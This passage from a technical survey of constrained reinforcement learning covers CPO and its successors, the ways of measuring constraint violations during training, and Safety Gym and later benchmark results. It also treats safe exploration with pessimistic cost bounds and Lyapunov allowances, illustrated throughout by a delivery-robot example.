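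The Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint is high when the actions that raise reward also raise cost, and when the policy is near or over its cost limit. CPO recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its previous value. Because $H$ is too large to invert, CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ iteratively with the conjugate gradient method. A line search then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the limits on both cost and policy change.

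Suppose the delivery robot with two routes starts by taking the short route on 10% of trips. With $\delta = 0.01$ and exact costs, CPO raises this share to 14%, then 19%, then 24.8%. The budget limits the fourth update to 25%, which is optimal, and the share stays there. At this point CPO calculates a Lagrange multiplier of 100, the value at which the two routes tie. A Lagrangian method that fully relearned its policy for each multiplier value would keep switching between the routes.

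### Recovery and a safety margin

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the budget. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b .$$

A robot that initially takes the short route on 50% of trips needs three such recovery steps, which lower the share to 43%, 36% and 29%. The trust region then includes 25%, and an ordinary update lowers the share to that level. The robot exceeds its budget until that fourth update.

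To allow for errors, Achiam and colleagues also tighten the constraint. They add to each step's cost the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state (within 20 steps for the more complex robots), which a small neural network learns to estimate during training. Keeping this larger total within budget leaves a margin on the true cost, and the added term gives the agent a signal before any violation occurs.

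### How much the guarantee allows

For an update that solves the surrogate problem, Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.0001} \approx 140 .$$

With a typical budget of 25, the guarantee allows an expected cost of 165. But if the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, its discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so even a policy that violates the rule at every step would satisfy the guarantee. The 2017 experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$, which raises the permitted excess to about 563 for the same $\epsilon$, while the largest possible total of a 0-or-1 cost rises only to 200.

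The formula is more useful for showing what controls the error. The permitted excess shrinks with the square root of $\delta$, so reducing it from 140 to 1 would require a $\delta$ nearly 20,000 times smaller if $\epsilon$ stayed the same. In practice, $\epsilon$ usually shrinks too as the policies get closer. The excess doesn't build up over successive updates, because each update starts from a new measurement of cost.

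The actual error can be far below the bound. A robot that enters the alley on 30% of trips and drives fast on 30% of those has an expected cost of 0.018. Under the surrogate constraint, it could raise both percentages to about 31.7%, which gives a true expected cost of 0.02006, slightly above the limit. Because this excess occurs even with perfect data, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) overstate the result in *Embedding Safety into RL* when they write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with unlimited samples.

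The guarantee is even weaker with limited data, because it assumes exact costs and advantages. It also doesn't cover recovery steps and, like the standard constraint, applies only to the average cost over episodes.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. Circle is the task from the fixed-penalty experiment, with a circle of radius 10 or 15 and a strip that extends 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the center line. In Gather, an agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. Budgets ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and humanoid in Circle.

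The main comparison was between CPO and a primal-dual method with the same trust region and line search. The only difference was that CPO recalculated its multiplier at each update, while the primal-dual method carried its multiplier over, so the experiment isolated the effect of recalculation. CPO held its cost close to the limit in all five combinations of agent and task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected before then, as in the Ant-Circle cost spike.

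Both methods constrained the tightened cost in four of the five combinations, so these results are for that cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO nearly met its budget without the margin, and adding the margin almost completely corrected the remaining error.

The comparison may somewhat favor CPO, because the primal-dual method had no damping and was tried with only two step sizes. CPO also needed tuning. For the ant and humanoid, one setting of the cost estimator exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, so finding a better value required a search. CPO later failed to stay within budget on the harder Safety Gym tasks.

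### Projecting back to the budget

Recovery steps can be slow because the trust region limits them too. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The agent first takes an ordinary TRPO step toward higher reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linear estimate of the cost constraint. The trust region doesn't limit this second step.

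For the robot that takes the short route on half its trips, the reward step raises the share to 57% and the projection lowers it to 25%, all in one update. The projection works perfectly here because the robot's cost is exactly linear in that share. In a larger problem, a long projection relies on the linear estimate far from where the data came from. Yang and colleagues' bound reflects this by replacing $\delta$ with a number that grows with the square of the current violation. For this robot, that number is 0.135 instead of 0.01, which makes the permitted excess 3.7 times larger for the same $\epsilon$.

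Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic tasks. One traffic task limited how long lights stayed red, and the other limited how long human drivers had to move slowly. On average, PCPO violated constraints about 3.5 times less than earlier methods and received 15% more reward. At equal reward, it violated constraints 66 times less than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather.

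Every method in these tests used $\delta = 0.0001$, a hundredth of the value in the CPO experiments. That choice favors projection, because at that value CPO would take about 37 updates to bring the delivery robot from 50% to 25%, while PCPO would still take one. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) also object in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that PCPO doesn't consistently outperform CPO.

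### A simpler update

Zhang and colleagues trace CPO's errors to sampling, to the linear and quadratic approximations, and to the approximate inversion of $H$. Their method, FOCOPS, avoids the last two by first solving the surrogate problem for the action probabilities themselves, without regard to what the network can represent:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \lambda A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\omega}\right).$$

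Actions become more likely when their reward advantage exceeds their cost advantage weighted by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate $\pi^*$ by ordinary gradient descent, leaving out states where the policy has already moved too far from the previous one.

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ has the same worst-case guarantee as CPO, but only with the right values of $\lambda$ and $\omega$. Finding them takes too much computation in large problems, so FOCOPS keeps $\omega$ fixed and adjusts $\lambda$ by the standard Lagrangian rule. In practice, FOCOPS is a Lagrangian method with a trust region. The guarantee doesn't extend to the network's policy.

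The tests included six robots with speed limits and two Circle tasks, with ten runs per method. These are four of the results. TRPO-Lagrangian is the version of PPO-Lagrangian that uses TRPO's update.

| Task | Cost limit | CPO reward (cost) | TRPO-Lagrangian reward (cost) | FOCOPS reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,612 (152.4) |
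| Walker2d | 81.9 | 1,040 (78.1) | 1,153 (80.8) | 2,486 (81.3) |
| Ant-Circle | 50.0 | 391 (50.0) | 417 (50.4) | 966 (49.9) |

FOCOPS had the highest reward on five of the six speed-limit tasks and both Circle tasks. But its average cost slightly exceeded the limit on two of the speed-limit tasks, while CPO's stayed within the limit on all six.

### Reshaping the trust region

In CPO, the budget has no influence on an update until the policy comes close to it. Milosevic and colleagues blame this, along with noisy cost estimates, for CPO's tendency to swing back and forth across the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance so that policies near the budget count as far away. If $m$ is the unused budget and $x$ is the estimated rise in cost, one version adds

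$$-\log\left(1 - \frac{x}{m}\right) - \frac{x}{m}$$

to the KL divergence. This term goes to infinity as $x$ approaches $m$, so with exact costs every policy in the trust region is feasible. A delivery robot with the short route on 20% of trips would move only to about 20.7%, whereas CPO would go straight to 25%. C-TRPO keeps approaching the optimum in ever smaller steps.

Estimation errors can still push the policy over budget. C-TRPO then minimizes cost until it falls to 80% of the budget, which prevents the policy from crossing back and forth at the boundary. In tests on eight tasks against nine other methods, its final policies had competitive returns and, unlike CPO's, met the budget on average. C-TRPO also accumulated less excess cost during training than the other high-return methods.

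Its performance depended heavily on accurate cost estimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses estimates that are too low. Its method stores unsafe states in memory and uses them to add an extra cost to a CPO-style constraint.

### Limiting the worst step

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the highest cost of any single step in an episode instead of the total. CPO's formulas are for sums, so they don't apply directly to a maximum. The method therefore includes the highest cost so far in the state and records only the increases in that cost. If four steps cost 1, 3, 2 and 5, the recorded increases are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5.

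The method's theoretical update includes the worst-case error in the constraint, whereas CPO leaves it out. For an episode of 1,000 steps with $\delta = 0.01$, that error is about $141\epsilon$. If costs are 0 or 1, the maximum can't exceed 1, so $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.007 for any update to satisfy the constraint. The working algorithm only approximates this update.

The guarantee also applies to each episode's maximum cost averaged over episodes. A robot whose maximum cost is 100 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the others has an expected maximum of only 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. Later versions include *Learn With Imagination* (2023), which constrains an "imaginary" worst-case cost, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024),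 which aims to satisfy the constraint with high probability instead of on average.

### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to chance constraints. Counting the episodes that exceed the budget gives a noisy signal, because at a limit of 2% a batch of 100 contains only about two. Their method instead uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of exceeding $d$ is at most $\alpha$ if

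$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1} \le d ,$$

whatever the distribution of costs. For $\alpha = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean must be seven standard deviations below the budget. If the budget is 25 and the standard deviation is 3, the mean can be at most 4.

Adding the running total of cost to the state lets CPO's methods estimate the variance of the total cost as well as its mean. If no policy in the trust region has a mean cost within budget, the update reduces the mean cost. If some policy in the trust region does, but none satisfies the Cantelli condition, the update moves the policy as close as possible to satisfying it. Otherwise, the update maximizes reward as usual.

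The tests allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the budget and used 30 runs per method. CPO's cost was 1 for each episode over budget and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs within the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Ant with a limited battery | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Navigation among hazards | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
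| Navigation among hazards | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Icy grid | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| Icy grid | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

The extra safety came with returns 30% to 67% lower than CPO's. In the ant and navigation tasks, every run ended with the Cantelli condition unsatisfied. Those policies mostly met the 2% limit anyway, because the inequality is so cautious. But assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse, understating the risk in the ant task by a factor of about two million.

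The method's advantage disappears when nonzero costs are rare. The delivery robot incurs a cost on only 1% of long trips, so most batches would provide little information about the variance. The method also inherits CPO's worst-case theory and its weaknesses. Tangri and Calliess note that their bound does not account for estimation error and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Raising reward and lowering risk together

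In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) aim for updates that increase return and reduce risk at the same time. They replace the total cost with a risk score between 0 and 1, which is zero only if the policy never violates a constraint. When the direction that increases return conflicts with the one that reduces risk, the method removes the conflicting part of each and combines what remains.

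Every such update provably improves both the return and the risk if the gradients are exact, both quantities change smoothly, and the step is small enough. Under a further condition on the risk gradient, the policy comes close to the lowest achievable risk within a finite number of updates and stays there. Neural networks trained on samples don't have exact gradients, and the smoothness constants that determine a safe step size are usually unknown.

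The method also has no budget for acceptable risk. For the delivery robot with two routes, the direction that raises reward is exactly opposite to the one that lowers risk, so removing the conflicting parts leaves nothing. The method then follows only the direction that lowers risk, and the robot always takes the long route, with a return of 6 instead of 7.

On four simulated navigation tasks, Hao and colleagues report violation rates of 0.3% to 4.9% for their method, compared with 4.8% to 50.2% for CPO and 7.8% to 62.4% for FOCOPS. However, CPO and FOCOPS limit only average cost, not how often violations occur. The new method's returns were higher than CPO's on two tasks and lower on the other two. In a simpler braking task, both CPO and the new method stopped the car in time from all 15 starting positions, but CPO's driving cost averaged 39% above the optimum, compared with 1% for the new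 method.

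## Counting violations while the agent learns

A policy can end training well within its budget even though the agent exceeded that budget for much of training. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward under a speed limit, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the final policies averaged 15.1 unsafe steps per episode, but the robot had broken the speed limit on 17% of its 10 million training steps.

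Constraint violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues worry about them because they expect more agents to train in the real world, especially for work around people, whose behavior is hard to simulate. They recommend measuring the agent's behavior throughout training, not only in separate tests. A log of each step's cost, each episode's length and the policy in use at the time is enough to calculate or estimate all the measures below.

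### Four ways to measure violation

Final violation is the amount by which the trained policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it doesn't. An operator needs this number before deploying the policy, but it doesn't include violations during training.

The cost rate covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}$$

If every episode has $T$ steps, the average training episode met the budget when $\rho_c T \le d$.

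Theorists more often use regret, a running total of how far the agent fell short of what it should have done. The version that counts only excess cost is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $k$.

Three possible training runs for the delivery robot, each of 10,000 trips, show how these measures differ. "Mixed" is the optimal policy, which takes the short route on a random 25% of trips.

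| Training run | Final violation | Expected collisions | Cost rate | Excess-only regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | 0 | 200 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Short for 2,500 trips, then long | 0 | 200 | 0.020 | 75 |
| Short for 5,000 trips, then mixed | 0 | 350 | 0.035 | 150 |

Final violation is the same for all three runs. The cost rate is the same for the first two, although in one of them the robot spent a quarter of its training colliding 2.5 times as often as the budget allows. Excess-only regret differs across all three, but it is zero for a run with 200 collisions.

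Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate because the same amount of cost usually means the same amount of risk, whether or not it falls within a budget. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that high costs early in a long run can have little effect on its final rate. If the robot in the last row drove another 90,000 trips on the long route, its cost rate would fall from 0.035 to 0.0125, while its expected collisions would rise from 350 to 1,250.

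Excess-only regret is also harder to measure because it depends on each policy's expected cost, which researchers have to estimate from samples. Suppose they estimate it separately from each batch of 100 trips in the run that was mixed throughout. Some batches will have more than two collisions by chance, and their excesses will add up to about 54 on average, although the true regret is zero.

None of these measures distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. Eckel and colleagues propose a fourth, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, $\ell_\tau$, and divide it by the episode's length $T_\tau$. They take the highest result in each batch and average over batches:

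$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{\ell_\tau}{T_\tau}\right]$$

They calculate this separately for each third of training, and can restrict the average to the worst batches. They reason that an agent learns where a safety boundary is by crossing it briefly, but does more harm and learns less if it stays on the wrong side for a long time. That makes sense for an overheating machine but not for collisions. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that leans on one parked car for 50 steps scores 0.05, while one that bumps into 50 cars, one at a time, scores 0.001.

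An unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. In Circle2D, a small test task that Eckel and colleagues designed, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside a forbidden region. Episodes last at most 50 steps. On three of the four difficulty levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training, about 0.2, because it took the shortest path through the forbidden region. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. They note that the cost curve shows this problem, so EMCC is best read alongside it.

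The score also depends on batch size, since the maximum over many episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode. In these experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the other three methods collected one, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

### The Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym is the historical baseline. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a path. The budget in the 2019 experiments was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Each method had three training runs per environment, with different random seeds.

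Point and car runs lasted 10 million steps. An agent that stayed exactly on budget throughout would therefore have a cost rate of 0.025 and take

$$0.025 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps. Doggo runs were ten times as long, so the same cost rate would mean 2.5 million. These numbers are acceptable only in a simulator.

To average over environments, Ray and colleagues divided each result by the result for PPO trained without constraints. A violation of 0.5, for example, means that the final policy exceeded the budget by half as much as PPO's did.

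| Method | Final violation | Cost rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |

The Lagrangian methods brought cost close to the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return doesn't make up for its violations.

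Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation of only 0.014. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a low cost but a return of zero, so it made no progress on the task. CPO's violation with Doggo was 1.065, slightly worse than having no constraint.

### Why the results for CPO conflict

In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept its cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method often exceeded it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their results contradict this. They infer that approximation errors prevent CPO from meeting the limit, and that the Safety Gym environments are harder than those used in earlier work. They did not test this explanation separately. The criticism came partly from Joshua Achiam, who was the lead author of the CPO paper and a co-author of Safety Gym.

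CPO and Lagrangian methods probably respond differently to a persistent error. If CPO always slightly underestimates an update's cost, it can make the same mistake at every update, because it recalculates its multiplier from scratch each time. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier as long as the measured cost is over budget, whatever the cause.

The experimental setups also differed, since Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in most of the 2017 tests. This may explain some of the gap, but CPO had nearly met its budget without the predictor in 2017. Ray and colleagues also tuned each type of algorithm by hand and caution that better settings may exist. Achiam (2021) recounts in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and prompted the work on PID control of the Lagrange multiplier.

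Later results suggest that CPO's performance depends on the type of task. Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, includes navigation and speed-limit tasks. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the navigation tasks it used assign costs for touching or displacing hazards and for leaving safe areas, while the speed-limit tasks assign costs for going too fast. OmniSafe's benchmark page *On-Policy Algorithms* gives final costs for 14 of these tasks after 10 million steps with a cost budget of 25.

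| Method | Speed-limit tasks within budget | Navigation tasks within budget | Mean final cost in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 40.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 32.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 28.7 |

Speed-limit violations may be easier for CPO to predict than the cost of moving through a cluttered area, because a robot's speed depends mostly on its own actions, while the navigation cost also depends on a layout that keeps changing. The Lagrangian methods did better than CPO in navigation, but they also usually exceeded the cost limit.

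OmniSafe's results also include methods that end an episode once its cost reaches the limit. On five of the eight navigation tasks, the PPO version has a final cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation. That number comes from the cutoff and doesn't show how quickly the agent reached the limit.

### Newer benchmarks

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter cost budget of zero and tested a wider range of robots, but ran only two seeds per method. With a point robot heading for goals among eight hazards, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian almost matched the return of unconstrained TRPO and cut its cost rate roughly in half, from 0.0067 to 0.0036 and 0.0034 respectively. With a four-legged ant, CPO had a return of 60.2 and a cost rate of 0.0092, both close to TRPO's 59.4 and 0.0097. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate of 0.0056, but its return was only 35.0. None of these agents met the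 zero budget, even at the end of training.

Eckel and colleagues also report return and training cost on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. Of the three methods in the table, only SAC-Lagrangian stores and reuses past experience.

| Task | Method | Return | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8 | 74.7 | 0.17 |
| Point, circle | CPO | 35.5 | 13.2 | 0.05 |
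| Point, circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 57.5 | 182.4 | 0.33 |
| Point, goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.6 | 27.1 | 0.05 |
| Point, goal | CPO | −0.4 | 42.6 | 0.01 |
| Point, goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 57.1 | 0.06 |
| Hopper, speed limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | 868 | 15.1 | 0.17 |
| Hopper, speed limit | CPO | 531 | 18.7 | 0.12 |
| Hopper, speed limit | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,218 | 264.9 | 0.72 |

Here CPO had the lowest cost rate on every task, the opposite of its record in Safety Gym. But its return on the goal task was about zero, so it seems to have stayed safe in training largely because it made little or no progress on the task. Its final cost on that task is also uncertain, because it comes from ten test episodes per run and the worst half averaged 85.2, which means the other half had no cost.

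OmniSafe tested CPO on the same goal task, with the same budget and number of steps, and got a return of 20.5 and a final cost of 28.8. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 18.5 in OmniSafe's tests and −1.6 in Eckel and colleagues' tests. Differences in implementation and tuning can evidently matter more than the choice of method, so a single benchmark table is weak evidence that one algorithm is safer than another.

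More training runs would at least reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from chance. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the simulator onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They used ten seeds, compared with three in Safety Gym. Their agents trained for 500 million steps with a budget of 25, and none of the seven safe methods was best across all tasks. Learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved. They also measured violations during training, but their main comparison ranks methods by the final policy.

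*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the algorithms it compared still struggled to reach a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the constraint boundary.

These benchmarks all test learning algorithms, and a good score is no evidence that a particular robot is safe to deploy. Achiam makes this point about Safety Gym, whose hazards are crude versions of those that real robots face.

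### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Theoretical guarantees can also hide violations. Many bound the sum of $J_c(\pi_k) - d$ over training without first replacing negative terms by zero, so an episode under budget offsets one over it, which is called error cancellation. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this sum "weak regret" and use "strong regret" for the version that adds up only the amounts over budget.

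The delivery robot that takes the short route for 2,500 trips and then the long route for 7,500 has a weak cost regret of

$$2{,}500 \times 0.03 - 7{,}500 \times 0.01 = 0 .$$

The differences in return also sum to zero, because the robot earns 3 more than the optimal policy's return of 7 on each early trip and 1 less on each later one. By both weak measures its training was perfect, although it never used the optimal policy and its excess-only regret is 75.

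Müller and colleagues stress that the training methods really do oscillate, so a better proof would not remove this problem. Until their paper, all known bounds for efficient primal-dual methods in an unknown environment allowed cancellation. Algorithms based on linear programming already had stronger guarantees, but they are harder to scale to large problems.

Their algorithm adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multipliers, which together give the training problem a single solution to converge to. It also explores optimistically, treating uncertain actions as being as good as the data plausibly allow. They prove that strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for both reward and cost, so the average excess per episode shrinks toward zero. The total can still grow. If it grew with the square root of the number of episodes, a hundred times as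 many episodes would produce ten times as much excess cost. The proof also requires a problem small enough to list every state, so it doesn't cover the neural networks used in the benchmarks.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives a much tighter bound on the total. Its algorithm starts with a budget stricter than the real one and reduces this safety margin as it learns. Total excess cost then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, while the strong regret in reward grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes. But the constant includes a potentially long initial period in which the proof allows every episode to be as bad as possible. For a one-step problem, if the remaining constant in the formula is 1, the prescribed margin in episode $t$ is at least $3.6\,t^{-1/6}$. The robot's safest route is only 0.01 under budget, so even that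 route would not meet the stricter budget until after about $2 \times 10^{15}$ trips. A practical version would need a far smaller margin than the one in the theorem.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) studies problems in which an agent picks one of several controllers in each round. It bounds the excess cost without cancellation and shows that this also limits cancellation in reward, where extra reward from unsafe rounds makes up for poor ones. A policy can earn more than the best feasible one only by exceeding the budget, and the gain is at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. The delivery robot's short route gains exactly this maximum, since it exceeds the budget by 0.03, the multiplier is 100, and the extra return is 3.

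### Why violations continue

Ray and colleagues point out that an algorithm with no model of its environment and no memory of earlier experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This limits the methods they tested, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which update the policy from the latest batch and then discard it. A delivery robot on the long route has no collisions in about 37% of batches of 100 trips, and such a batch contains no evidence that either route is dangerous. The cost network may retain some of what it learned earlier, but each update without a collision can weaken that knowledge.

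Ray and colleagues therefore suggested algorithms that store past experience or learn a model of the environment. Storing experience has not been enough on its own. In Eckel and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium tests, SAC-Lagrangian could reuse its last 500,000 steps but still had a higher cost rate than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks. It also began each run with 50,000 random steps, and stored experience doesn't include dangers the agent hasn't encountered. Preventing the first violation requires information from outside the agent's experience, for example through a filter that blocks unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium.

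## Preventing violations from the first step

An agent that knows nothing about which actions are unsafe cannot avoid all of them. A delivery robot that has never driven either route can only guess, and if it guesses the short one, it exceeds its budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes safe exploration as generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. Every method that prevents violations during learning relies on such knowledge, and the methods differ mainly in how much they need.

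### What a clean record proves

Suppose human drivers have made 100 trips on a new route without a collision. The observed collision rate is zero, but a route with a true rate of 2% would produce a record like this about 13% of the time. A cautious operator therefore uses an upper bound, the rate $p$ at which $n$ clean trips would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

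| Trips without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Treating the upper bound as if it were the true cost is called pessimism. With a budget of 0.02, the robot may not switch to this route after 100 clean trips, but it may after 149. Pessimism can also exclude good routes. The long route's true collision rate is 1%, which is within the budget, but the chance that its first 149 trips are all clean is only 22%. With one collision, it would need 236 trips in total to qualify.

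If nobody else has driven the short route, the robot can use the unused part of its collision budget to test it. Suppose the robot knows that the long route averages 0.01 collisions per trip and assumes that every short trip ends in a collision. It can still take the short route on 1% of trips and stay within its limit of 0.02 collisions per trip. After 100 short trips with five collisions, the upper bound on the short route's collision rate is about 10%, so the robot can take that route on 11% of trips. After 1,000 short trips with 50 collisions, the bound is about 6.3% and the share is 19%. With more data, the share rises toward the optimal 25%. An agent that rechecks its bounds after every trip has more chances to be wrong, so algorithms use wider bounds than these.

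### Starting from one safe policy

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts without a safe policy, so it allows violations during an initial estimation phase, which ends with a policy strictly within the limit. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation is at most the number of episodes in that phase times the largest violation possible in one episode.

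Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, avoid that phase by assuming a baseline policy with a known expected cost $d_b$ below the budget $d$. Their algorithm replaces the cost of each action with a pessimistic one:

$$\bar c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + u_c(s,a) + H\,u_P(s,a).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average cost observed so far, $u_c$ is the uncertainty in that average, and $u_P$ is the uncertainty about which state comes next. The episode length $H$ multiplies $u_P$ because an unexpected next state can affect the cost of every remaining step. Both uncertainties shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits.

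Pessimism alone would keep the agent on its baseline, because the actions it has tried least get the highest cost estimates. DOPE therefore adds a reward bonus for those actions and plans with the most favorable transition probabilities that the data allow. In Bura and colleagues' tests, an earlier algorithm that used only the reward bonus stayed on the baseline for long stretches.

With high probability, every policy DOPE uses provably has an expected cost within budget. The agent must first follow the baseline policy for a period that grows with $1/(d-d_b)^2$, where $d$ is the budget and $d_b$ is the baseline's expected cost. Halving the unused budget therefore makes this period four times as long. In 20 simulated runs on each of two small problems, one of them streaming media over a wireless link, DOPE had no violations. An algorithm that explored optimistically without the pessimistic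 costs had many violations.

The proof covers only problems with few enough states to list, and its bounds are loose for rare events. For the delivery robot, with two million planned trips and 95% confidence, Bura and colleagues' formulas guarantee that DOPE can move beyond the baseline only after about 1.7 million trips on the long route.

Pessimism can also limit the size of each policy update. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits each step so that it never uses up more than half of the safety margin supported by the data. Its guarantee also covers the slightly altered policies that the agent tries in order to find a better direction. The permitted probability of failure adds up over updates, so keeping the total within 5% over 1,000 updates requires setting it to 0.005% for each update.

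### Turning the budget into a limit at every state

A safe baseline also makes it possible to split an episode's budget into limits on single decisions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, do this with a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. Here the function $L(s)$ is an allowance for all future cost from state $s$. A policy is feasible if it satisfies

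$$c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')] \le L(s) \ \text{ in every state}, \qquad L(s_0) \le d .$$

At each step, the immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance, $L(s)$. Summing this inequality over the episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, the allowance at the initial state.

The simplest allowance is the baseline's expected future cost plus an equal share of the unused budget at each step. With a budget of 25, a baseline cost of 15 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the share is $(1-0.99)\times(25-15) = 0.1$. In any state, the new policy may choose actions that raise expected future cost by up to 0.1 over the baseline's choice. The improved policy then becomes the next baseline.

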